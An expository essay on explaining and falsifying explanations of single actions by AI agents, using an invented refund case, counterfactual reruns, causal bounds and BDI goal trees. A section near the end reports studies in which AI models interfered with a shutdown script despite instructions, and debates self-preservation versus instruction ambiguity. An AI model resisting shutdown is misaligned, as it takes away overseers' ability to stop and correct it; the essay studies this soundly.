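# Explaining Single Decisions by Autonomous AI Agents, and Testing the Explanations

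## What is being asked when someone asks why an agent took one action?

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions and operate software. These agents answer customers, write and run code, and make purchases. When an agent does something unexpected, the person asking why may be a customer, the engineer who has to fix the fault, or an official with a legal right to an answer.

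Explainable AI is the research field that tries to answer this question. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, note that most of the field's algorithms deal with supervised learning, where a model takes one input and returns one prediction. An agent's action is harder to explain because it comes partway through a sequence of actions and results. Another difficulty, which is older and not specific to machines, is that "why did it do that?" can be several different questions.

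### The agent loop

Researchers test customer-service agents in simulated businesses, and the online shop in *τ-bench* (2024) shows the parts of the loop plainly. The shop's database forms the state, $s$, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent has two kinds of action, $a$. It can call a tool (a small program that reads or changes particular records), or it can write to the customer. What comes back, whether a record or a reply, is an observation, $o$. A refund call changes the database, the tool returns a confirmation, and the agent chooses again. The full sequence of states, observations and actions in one run is the trajectory:

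$$\tau = (s_0, o_0, a_0, s_1, o_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, o_T)$$

The agent has less than this to go on. At step $t$ it has only the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$, without the states behind the observations. The rule that maps what the agent has in front of it to its next action is its policy. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) writes the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, c)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the history and some added context $c$, for a model with weights $\theta$. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Many agents also keep a memory between conversations, so it helps to add a term $m_t$ for that:

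$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t, c, m_t)$$

The answer to "why" may lie in any symbol on the right. The context $c$ includes the prompt, the standing instructions that tell a support agent the shop's rules and which tools it may use. An agent can write to memory as well as read from it. In *RetailBench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated supermarket over many days and can store long notes with one of its tools, so a price change on one day can depend on a note from an earlier day. The history contains tool results and messages, and the agent's own actions affect both. The simulated customers in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) respond to what the agent has just written, so if the agent fails to ask a question early on, it may lack a fact it needs later.

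The sign $\sim$ stands for chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the probability of a refund at some point in a conversation is 0.7, repeated runs from that exact point will end in a refund about seven times in ten, and this share is the behaviour rate. The agent's surroundings also add randomness. In *CXBench* (2026), the tools are deterministic, but the conversations still vary because a second language model plays the customer.

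### An invented refund

In an invented case, a customer of an online shop writes that a lamp arrived broken, attaches a photo, and adds that a manager has already approved a refund. The shop's rules, which are in the agent's prompt, allow a refund if a photo shows the damage or if a manager has entered an approval in the order record. A customer's word does not count as an approval. The agent looks up the order, which contains no approval. It opens the photo, which shows a crack in the base. It then calls the refund tool and tells the customer that it has refunded the lamp because the photo shows the damage.

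Nothing visibly went wrong here, but it is still unclear why the agent paid the refund. A "why" question can have several true answers, and which of them explains anything depends on what the asker wants to know. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) illustrates this with a red car. Someone who asks why the car is red could be told about wavelengths of light, the person who painted it, or the owner's favourite colour. The question about the refund has four kinds of answer that need to be kept separate.

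One question is what in the agent's history, context, memory and weights actually caused it to call the refund tool. Perhaps it was the sentence about the manager, and the agent would otherwise have passed the case to a human.

The agent's reason for acting is a consideration on which it based its choice. It might be "the lamp is cracked" or "a manager has approved this". Philosophers call this a motivating reason.

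A justification is a consideration that makes an action right, whether or not it moved the agent to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who taxes sugary drinks because her husband's firm sells low-sugar ones. The tax will reduce childhood obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she does not act for that reason. Likewise, the crack justifies the refund under the shop's rules even if the agent did not consider it. A correct outcome also doesn't show that an action was justified. In *τ-bench*, an agent can issue a return without the explicit customer confirmation the rules require and still leave the database exactly as it should be. An auditor who looks only at the outcome would miss the violation and learn nothing about the action's cause or motive.

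The last kind of answer refers to the agent's training. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey that draws on more than 250 social science publications, gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". For the refund, the parallel answer might be that the developers rewarded conversations that ended with a satisfied customer. This explains how the weights came to favour refunds, but not why the agent gave one in this conversation, since the same weights also produced every refusal.

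### Reasons as causes

The standard argument against treating an action's cause and the reason for it as separate questions, one for engineers and the other for everyone else, comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. He made it in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. For example, he flips a switch because he wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. But someone can have such a reason and take the action it supports without acting for that reason.

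Davidson gives the example of a poisoner who wants to save Charles pain and also wants him out of the way. Both motives fit the act, so the fit cannot show which of them he acted on, and he may himself be mistaken about it. Davidson argues that we can say he did it because he wanted to save Charles pain only if that reason caused the act. His argument is partly by elimination. Rival accounts explain an act by placing it in a pattern of rules, purposes and circumstances, but a motive the poisoner had and did not act on fits that pattern just as well as the one he acted on.

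The refund has the same structure. The crack and the claim of approval are both in the agent's history, and the crack would be a sensible reason for a refund. But if the agent would have paid on the claim alone and refused on the photo alone, then "because the lamp was cracked" is false as a statement of its reason. The claim of approval can still be the reason even though it was untrue. Davidson points out that if I step on your toes because I believe you stepped on mine, the belief explains my action even if it is mistaken, though it doesn't justify it.

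He was writing about people, and whether a language model has wants and beliefs is disputed, but his argument applies to agents either way. If we treat a reason as a consideration available to the agent in its history, context or memory, having a reason is still different from acting on it.

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, sets a weaker requirement than the causal view. He counts behaviour as action if it can be explained both by a mechanism and by reasons, and he does not require the reasons to be causes. In his example, a household robot leaves the dishes unwashed and, when its owner asks why, replies that its joints are rusting and a mechanic advised it to stay away from water. If such exchanges routinely go well, Hooker thinks the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent. That may be enough for his purpose, which is to work out what people and machines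 owe one another. But it is not enough to explain why the dishes are dirty, because a robot whose washing routine had crashed could give the same coherent answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as dominant, but notes that some philosophers think acting with an intention involves a purpose that causal guidance does not capture.

Causation is also not sufficient. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) discusses Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and his belief caused the fall, but he did not choose it. Something similar could happen with the refund. Suppose that any attachment makes the agent more willing to pay, and that a picture of a cat works as well as a picture of a cracked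 lamp. Then the photo caused the refund, but the crack had nothing to do with it. An explanation therefore has to specify which feature of the photo mattered.

### Why this rather than that

Miller reports wide agreement in philosophy and psychology that "why" questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened rather than Q, often without mentioning Q. He follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P the fact and Q the foil. For example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a bad answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason to do either.

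The refund has at least three natural foils, and no single answer works for all of them. If the foil is refusing the refund, the crack in the lamp may be the explanation. If the foil is sending a new lamp, the crack can't be the explanation, since it is equally a reason to send a replacement; perhaps the customer had asked for money, or the prompt mentioned refunds first. If the foil is referring the case to a human, the claim about the manager is the obvious candidate.

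Miller distinguishes between a foil and a counterfactual, which are easy to confuse. The foil is a different outcome, while the counterfactual is a claim about what the agent would have done if a possible cause had been different, for instance if the customer had never mentioned a manager. A good contrastive answer needs to include both an alternative action and a difference in the circumstances that would have led to it.

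Miller, following Van Bouwel and Weber, also describes contrasts between cases and across time. Someone may ask why this customer got a refund when another with a similar photo did not. If the same model handled both, training cannot explain the difference, which must lie in the conversations, the memory or chance. Someone else may ask why the agent grants a refund today when it refused an identical request in March. In that case, new weights or a rewritten prompt may be the explanation.

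Van Bouwel and Weber do not accept that every question has a hidden foil. They think people sometimes just want to know how a fact came about, which requires an answer that follows an unbroken chain of causes. Lipton separately points out a practical advantage of contrastive questions, which is that explaining P rather than Q requires citing only the difference between the two cases, whereas explaining P on its own requires citing all its causes. This is a strong argument for making people state the foil when an agent's next action depends on billions of weights and a long history.

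### One decision and the system's habits

"The agent usually refunds customers who send photos" describes how the agent behaves in general. It may be true of ten thousand conversations and still be a false explanation of one in which the photo made no difference. Miller distinguishes explaining a particular fact from explaining a general relationship, and reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them.

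Davidson argues that we can know what caused one event before we know a general law that covers it. He can be certain that a window broke because a rock struck it, having watched it happen, without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He does hold that some law covers the case, perhaps in quite different terms from "rock" and "window". On this view, someone could explain why an agent issued a single refund without first understanding the whole agent.

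An agent can act differently each time it is run from the same point. Suppose the behaviour rate for a refund is 0.7 from the point just before the agent paid, and 0.1 from the same point with the sentence about the manager removed. Both rates describe this one decision, not an average over customers. On the probabilistic accounts of causation that Miller lists, a cause raises the probability of its effect, so the sentence was a cause of the refund. But because the rate without the sentence is still 0.1, nobody can be certain that this particular run would have gone differently without it.

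### Faithful and plausible

The agent in the invented case explained its action by saying that the photo shows the damage. A customer or supervisor would probably accept that explanation, but it may not be the real reason for the action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse in that situation than one the judge would have distrusted.

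Asking people to rate explanations does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. A measurable benefit to users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

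Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people watch short driving scenarios and explain what one of the cars did, then had 382 others judge the explanations. The raters preferred explanations that cited a purpose to those that described how the car would have behaved in a different scenario. The more purposeful an explanation seemed, the better and more trustworthy they judged it. People referred to the mental states of self-driving cars as readily as to those of human drivers. The explanations came from onlookers, so the ratings measure only plausibility. Still, they suggest that an agent that describes its refund as a sensible response to a cracked lamp will satisfy most listeners, whatever actually caused the refund.

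Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves out part of the process. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can vary from task to task and even from one input to the next. "Mostly the claim about the manager, and the photo a little" could then be a fairly faithful explanation of this refund, even if the method that produced it fails on the next customer.

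## When can an explanation of one decision be proved wrong?

An explanation is falsifiable if it rules out some result of a test that somebody could run. In the invented case, the agent told the customer that it had refunded the lamp because the photo shows the damage. As stated, this explanation rules out almost nothing. If the agent refunds the next cracked lamp, the explanation seems confirmed, and if the agent refuses, a defender can reply that the next case was different. The explanation needs several additions before it is falsifiable.

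Whoever offers the explanation has to name the exact cause, down to the feature of the photo that mattered, and specify a change to test it, such as removing the photo and nothing else. They also have to predict how far the behaviour rate will shift and set a minimum shift that the result must reach. "The agent will refund less often" is too weak a prediction, because almost any edit to a language model's input changes its probabilities slightly, so a fall of one percentage point would count as a success. Finally, they have to state which version of the agent and which conditions the explanation covers, since the agent may behave differently with a new model or a rewritten prompt.

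The explanation then becomes a testable claim, for example that removing the photo just before the agent decided to pay would lower the refund rate by at least 30 percentage points, given the same version of the agent, prompt, order record and tools. This is more detail than a customer would want, but an engineer who can restore the agent to that point can test whether it is false.

### From Popper to explainable AI

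The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific statement is about reality only insofar as it is falsifiable. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) open *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* by quoting him, and apply this requirement to neural networks. One of their case studies is the saliency map, a heat map meant to show which parts of an image mattered most to a network's answer. They describe an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after the experimenters had reset all the network's weights. Many maps also looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that has no information about the network, and they seemed right because people look at edges too.

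Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis by rewriting one in stages. They begin with the claim that neurons which respond to particular features are "the foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could contradict this, because nobody has said what it would mean for it to be false. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, but their existence is little evidence that the network uses them. A better version predicts that disabling them will lower the network's accuracy. The version they call strong predicts that accuracy will drop in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and includes a rival hypothesis that predicts a different result.

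Explanations of the refund can be made more testable in the same way. "The agent wanted to help the customer" is too vague to be proved wrong. "The agent opened the photo" is true, but shows only that the photo was available. "Without the photo, the refund rate will fall by at least 30 points" can be proved wrong. It is better still to state the rival explanation, that the agent paid because of the sentence about the manager, and to predict the result of each edit.

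Falsifiability also matters for deciding who is to blame. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) list 27 open problems in the field, including the lack of criteria for when an explanation is falsifiable. They point out that a wrong explanation of a mistake can put the blame on people who had no part in it, and that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an explanation's accuracy when nobody knows what would make it incorrect. They recommend hypothesis testing in the spirit of Popper but do not work out the criteria.

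*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a hypothesis, in ordinary language, about what a model does, which predicts the model's output on a stated range of inputs. By this definition, a heat map is a measurement that might suggest an explanation. The paper also requires that an explanation be open to criticism, hard to vary, and no more credible because a famous person proposed it. The second requirement is especially useful for agents. For example, the explanation that the agent paid because it cares about customers is easy to vary, since someone could substitute "because it wanted to close the case quickly" without changing any prediction.

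Schirris and colleagues tried this on a model that scores tissue images for the risk from colorectal cancer, and they were able to identify which parts of an explanation were wrong. The explanation, suggested by earlier analyses, was that aggressive tumour growth and tumour cells spreading into fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. The researchers slid a small window across the tissue so that one feature at a time came into view. Fat cells among tumour cells consistently raised the score, as predicted. Healthy glands also raised it, contrary to the explanation. Immune cells seemed to lower it in many places but raised it in one.

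They also gave the language model GPT-4o a description of each image and an explanation, and asked it to predict the score. On the 29 images with the most extreme scores, the detailed explanation gave an AUROC of 0.79. (The AUROC is the chance of ranking a random high-scoring image above a random low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A reversed explanation gave 0.11, and an irrelevant one about cows and camels gave 0.60, within the margin of error of guessing. A crude explanation that mentioned only tumour cells and immune cells gave 0.77, so the test could detect a bad explanation but could not distinguish the detailed one from the crude one.

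Researchers still skip this kind of checking quite often. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed a small sample of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for papers on explainability, which includes whether any experiment could refute the main claim.

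### Predicting the agent on altered inputs

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps an observer predict what a system will do on altered inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to measure it for free-form explanations that a model writes in ordinary language. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation that all birds can fly. An observer who relies on this explanation will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly. If the model answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the observer about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

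In their notation, a model gives an explanation $e_x$ for its output on an input $x$. For each altered input $x'$, the observer infers an output $h_{e_x}(x')$, or declines to answer if the explanation has no bearing on the case. Let $C^*$ be the set of altered inputs on which the observer can infer something, and $o_{x'}$ what the model in fact outputs. The precision of the explanation is the share of correct inferences:

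$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_{e_x}(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

A second measure, generality, is higher when the inputs in $C^*$ are more varied. If nobody can infer anything from an explanation, $C^*$ is empty and the explanation is unfalsifiable. For example, an observer can't use "The agent wanted to help the customer" to predict what will happen if the photo disappears.

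Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their own answers with a precision of roughly 80% on yes-or-no questions, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in Muslim countries, then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people judged the explanations to be. The researchers concluded that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more accurate.

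Precision alone gives an explanation too much credit, since an observer may be able to predict the model without it. Someone who knows how shops work might guess that removing evidence of damage makes a refund less likely. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore uses two phases. A predictor $P$ sees the original input, the model's answer and the altered input, and makes a prediction. It then predicts again with the explanation $e$ added:

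$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}})$$

The explanation is useful to the extent that the second prediction is better than the first. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two-phase design with both people and language models as predictors.

Simulatability is close to faithfulness but not the same. Chen and colleagues note that a printout of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human observer. An explanation can also predict decisions well without being faithful. If customers who mention a manager nearly always attach a photo, an explanation that cites the photo will predict most refunds correctly even if the photo has no effect on the decision. The error will show up only on altered inputs that include one without the other.

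Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that produces such inputs on a large scale, and describe it in *Would this change your answer?*. CHIVE samples 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts. Most of the prompts come from real conversations. A second language model reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

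In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, only 1 response in 30 contained the error. The names upper and lower also triggered it, while multiplier and offset did not. The explanation that Gemma relied on the names and did not follow the arithmetic makes a prediction for each new pair of names, so someone could refute it in an afternoon by testing more pairs.

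Karvonen and colleagues evaluate only claims that an edit shifts the behaviour rate by at least 30 points. They score a claim as true if the measured shift was 50 points or more and as false if it was 15 or less, and they leave out edits that fall between. They rely only on the measured shifts, not the investigator's written explanations, because many of those explanations are probably wrong in part.

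### Testing two explanations of the refund

Suppose an engineer tests both explanations of the refund this way. The numbers are invented. She restores the agent to the point just before it paid and runs it 30 times with nothing changed, 30 times without the photo, and 30 times without the sentence about the manager. If either explanation is right, removing the cause it gives should lower the refund rate by at least 30 percentage points.

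| Change | Refunds in 30 runs | Fall in refund rate | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | | |
| Photo removed | 25 | 7 points | −10 to 24 points |
| Manager sentence removed | 4 | 77 points | 60 to 93 points |

The interval allows for the luck of the draw. For rates $p_1$ and $p_0$, each from $n$ runs, an approximate 95% interval for the fall is

$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

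With $p_1 = 27/30$ and $p_0 = 25/30$, the difference is 7 points, plus or minus 17. The top of that interval is 24, which is below 30, so "because of the photo" is false as stated. "Because of the sentence about the manager" passes easily.

The photo may still have had an effect. It could have raised the refund rate by 10 points, or even slightly lowered it. The engineer would need about 350 runs of each kind to measure the effect to within 5 points either way. Someone might still defend the photo explanation by claiming that the photo raised the rate by 5 points. That could be true, but it is a new claim that needs its own test, and it doesn't explain well why the agent paid. To prevent this kind of revision, the engineer has to set the threshold before the reruns.

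Removing one thing at a time can also mislead. If either the photo or the sentence were enough for the agent to pay, removing just one would leave the refund rate high, and both explanations would fail the test even though the two causes together produced the refund. The engineer's figures rule this out, because the agent paid in only 4 of the 30 runs that kept the photo but removed the sentence.

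The surviving explanation could still be wrong in its details. Perhaps any confident claim would have worked, or any extra sentence that made the customer sound impatient. The engineer could replace "a manager has approved this" with "my neighbour thinks this is fair" and see whether the refunds continue.

### One decision, many reruns

The customer's refund happened only once, and since the agent sometimes paid without the sentence, it might have happened anyway. What the customer or an auditor wants to know is the probability of necessity. This is the probability that, given that the cause was present and the outcome occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates the definition by Tian and Pearl for a cause $X$ and an outcome $Y$ that are each either present (1) or absent (0):

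$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1)$$

Here $Y_{x'}$ is the outcome there would have been without the cause. Nobody can measure this directly, because no single run both contains the sentence and lacks it. But Tian and Pearl proved in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) that the two rates confine the answer to a range. With $x$ for the cause present, $x'$ for the cause absent and $y$ for the outcome, and provided that the cause does not make the outcome rarer, the bounds are

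$$\frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{P(\text{not } y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The engineer's figures give 0.85 to 0.96 for the sentence about the manager and 0.07 to 0.19 for the photo.

These numbers come from treating chance as a draw from 30 equally likely tickets, each of which settles what the agent would do both with the sentence and without it. With the sentence, 27 tickets lead to a refund, and without it, 4 do. The actual refund came from one of the 27. At most 4 of those lead to a refund either way, so at least 23 lead to one only with the sentence, and the probability that the refund depended on the sentence is at least 23/27, or 0.85. The probability is highest if 3 of the 4 tickets that give a refund without the sentence are the 3 that give a refusal with it. Then only 1 of the 27 leads to a refund either way, and the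 probability is 26/27, or 0.96. If removing the sentence could never turn a refusal into a refund, the lower figure would be exact.

The bounds depend on the assumption that the presence of the cause is unrelated to how the agent would respond with or without it, which Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, or no confounding. Ordinary customer records would often violate this assumption. Customers who invent approvals may also write more insistently, and the insistence may persuade the agent instead. In a rerun, the engineer decides whether to include the sentence, so the assumption is reasonable if her edit changes nothing else. The actual refund must also have been made under the same conditions as the reruns. The bounds are also calculated as if the rates were known, but 4 refunds in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.3, which would make the lower bound for the sentence 0.67.

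The probability of necessity can disagree with a threshold in percentage points, and the disagreement is large for rare actions. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's account in 2% of runs from a given point, but in only 0.1% after an engineer removes a misleading note from its memory. The fall of 1.9 points is far below a threshold of 30, but the note made deletion 20 times as likely. Tian and Pearl show that the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 minus the inverse of this ratio, here 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, so the note was very probably necessary for any deletion that happened. A threshold in points suits actions that the agent takes often. Someone investigating a rare accident should predict a ratio instead, and will need many more reruns to test it.

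### When the test is at fault

A failed prediction doesn't always mean that the explanation is false. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the edit removed only the supposed cause. The photo explanation specified removing the photo just before the agent decided to pay. The agent had already opened it by then, so its history may contain a note that the base is cracked. If the engineer deleted the attachment but left the note, the agent still had the information, and 25 refunds in 30 runs would be unsurprising even if the explanation were true. The customer's statement that the lamp arrived broken also remained in every run, so the reruns might refute "because of the photo" without refuting "because the lamp was damaged".

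An edit can also shift the decision for a reason other than the one being tested. If the photo is removed but the customer's message still says "see attached," the agent may refuse because the attachment is missing. An engineer would then wrongly conclude that what the photo showed had affected the decision. Replacing the photo with one of an intact lamp would better test whether the crack mattered. Deleting an irrelevant sentence of similar length would show how much the agent reacts to any deletion.

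Karvonen and colleagues faced both problems. Some of their investigator's edits changed several things at once. In other cases the behaviour was unstable. For example, small changes in phrasing changed a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. The researchers used language models to filter out edits that were confounded, were hard to reproduce or lacked a coherent mechanism. Their main conclusions were much the same without the filters.

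A low score may also result from mistakes by the predictor and not from a bad explanation. Schirris and colleagues, who use GPT-4o as the predictor, acknowledge that it reads medical images imperfectly. More generally, Leavitt and Morcos say that researchers must be able to tell whether a result comes from the method or from the system under study.

A defender can always say that the edit was bad, and could use this to avoid ever giving up an explanation. The reply is legitimate if it leads to another test. For example, if the agent's leftover note about the crack explains the 25 refunds, deleting the note as well should lower the rate by 30 points. If that prediction also fails, and the defender finds another fault in the edit without predicting anything new, the explanation can no longer be proved wrong.

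### A proof about complete explanations

All of these tests evaluate partial explanations. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that if an AI performs a complex task well, no explanation of it can be both short enough for a person to understand and completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if someone could calculate from it, to any precision, how likely the AI is to produce each possible output.

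Their theorem holds for each input $x$ and output $y$ separately:

$$-\log Q_A(y \mid x) + L|e_x| + 2\log(L|e_x| + 1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

$Q_A(y \mid x)$ is the probability the AI assigns to $y$ given $x$. If $y$ is the right output and the AI performs well, this probability is high and the first term is small. $|e_x|$ is the length of the explanation, and $L$ and $c$ are constants that don't depend on the AI. $C(y \mid x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output, the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$.

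This is because a completely faithful explanation lets a reader calculate the AI's probabilities, and then identify $y$ from a short code if the AI gives it a high probability. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces $y$, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program, apart from the small correction terms in the inequality. If good outputs are complex and the AI is good at producing them, the explanation must therefore be long.

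The theorem applies to each input separately, so it holds even for an explanation of a single decision. It also covers the system's internal activity, if the numbers inside the system count as part of its output. Suzuki and Wang conclude that rules for AI should not assume that complete faithfulness is possible.

The proof still leaves a good deal of room for short, accurate explanations. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the purpose, and say that complete faithfulness may be achievable where people can accept a simpler system with worse performance. They have no result about how faithful a partial explanation can be, and they acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment in practice. How much the inequality rules out also depends on which output is chosen as $y$. In the refund example, the full text of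 the agent's reply may be complex, but whether the agent called the refund tool is a single yes or no, with so little complexity that the inequality rules out almost nothing. The explanation "It refunds nine times in ten, and about one time in ten without the sentence about the manager" is short and could be accurate.

### A disputed motive

Explanations in terms of motives are harder to test, because people rarely agree on what a motive predicts. The best-known recent case concerns agents that resist being switched off. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported it in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Its researchers gave agents a series of simple problems. Partway through, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the agent received a message saying that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut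 it down. The researchers counted the agent as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

One explanation is that the agents were trying to preserve themselves. Another is that they were told both to finish the task and to accept shutdown, without being told clearly which took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the second explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Palisade's set-up and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. Written reasoning is weak evidence by itself, but they also changed the prompt to say that complying with shutdown took priority, and the resistance vanished. The same clarification worked for OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports that a participant in a one-week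 project later reproduced both Palisade's finding and this one. After the clarification, o4-mini complied in all 100 runs, which is still compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 3%.

Palisade's results count against the ambiguity explanation for some models. Its researchers had tried a series of increasingly clear prompts, ending with the instruction that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer prompts reduced the resistance but did not end it in OpenAI's reasoning models. Palisade's fuller 2026 paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials (with a 95% interval of 96% to 98%), despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were also less likely to obey that instruction when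 it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. Ambiguity does not easily explain this, since an instruction's priority ought to be clearer in a more authoritative place.

So ambiguity explains well what Gemini 2.5 Pro did in this set-up, but it is a poor explanation of shutdown resistance across all models. The conflict over OpenAI's models is harder to judge because both teams told the models that shutdown took priority, but in different words, and either team's wording may have changed something besides clarity. Either way, the case for widespread resistance is weak. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against it.

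Self-preservation has not been refuted either, because its defenders can state it in a weaker form. In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader suggested that a model might recognise that staying on is useful for many goals, but not consider this a strong enough reason to override an explicit order. This also predicts that resistance will vanish when the order is clear, so the clarified prompt cannot distinguish it from the ambiguity explanation. A reply separated a general tendency to stay on from a narrower one, in which the model resists only because shutdown would interrupt its current task. Experimenters could test for the difference by announcing the shutdown after the agent had answered the last problem, when only an agent with the general tendency would still have a reason to interfere.

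## How do agents built on explicit goals or trained by reward explain an action?

In the shutdown dispute, researchers had to infer a motive from behaviour, because nobody can look one up in a language model. An older kind of agent, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, stores its information, goals and current plans as separate pieces of data. The agent consults this data to choose each action, and an engineer can print it out. The terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" come from psychology, but here they refer to the stored data. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing.

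### Reading a reason off a goal tree

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that fetches coffee. The agent's program is a tree with "get coffee" at the top and three options below. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, which can be the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has decent free coffee, if Ann is in. The shop has good coffee, but it costs money.

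Suppose the agent picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. Someone asks why it picked up its own card. The explanation program starts from that action and climbs the tree, collecting three kinds of factor:

- Desires are the goals above the action. The program skips goals that only offer a choice, since "get kitchen coffee" is more informative than "get coffee".
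- Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible, and the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
- Valuings are preferences over options that were open to the agent but that it did not take.

This gives six factors. If the person asks why the agent took its own card *rather than a colleague's*, the program drops what the two actions have in common and keeps only what affects the choice between them.

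| Factor | Kind | Kept if the foil is a colleague's card |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

How many factors the rule leaves out depends on the foil. If the person asks why the agent did not go to the shop, the two paths separate at the top of the tree, so the rule keeps all six factors.

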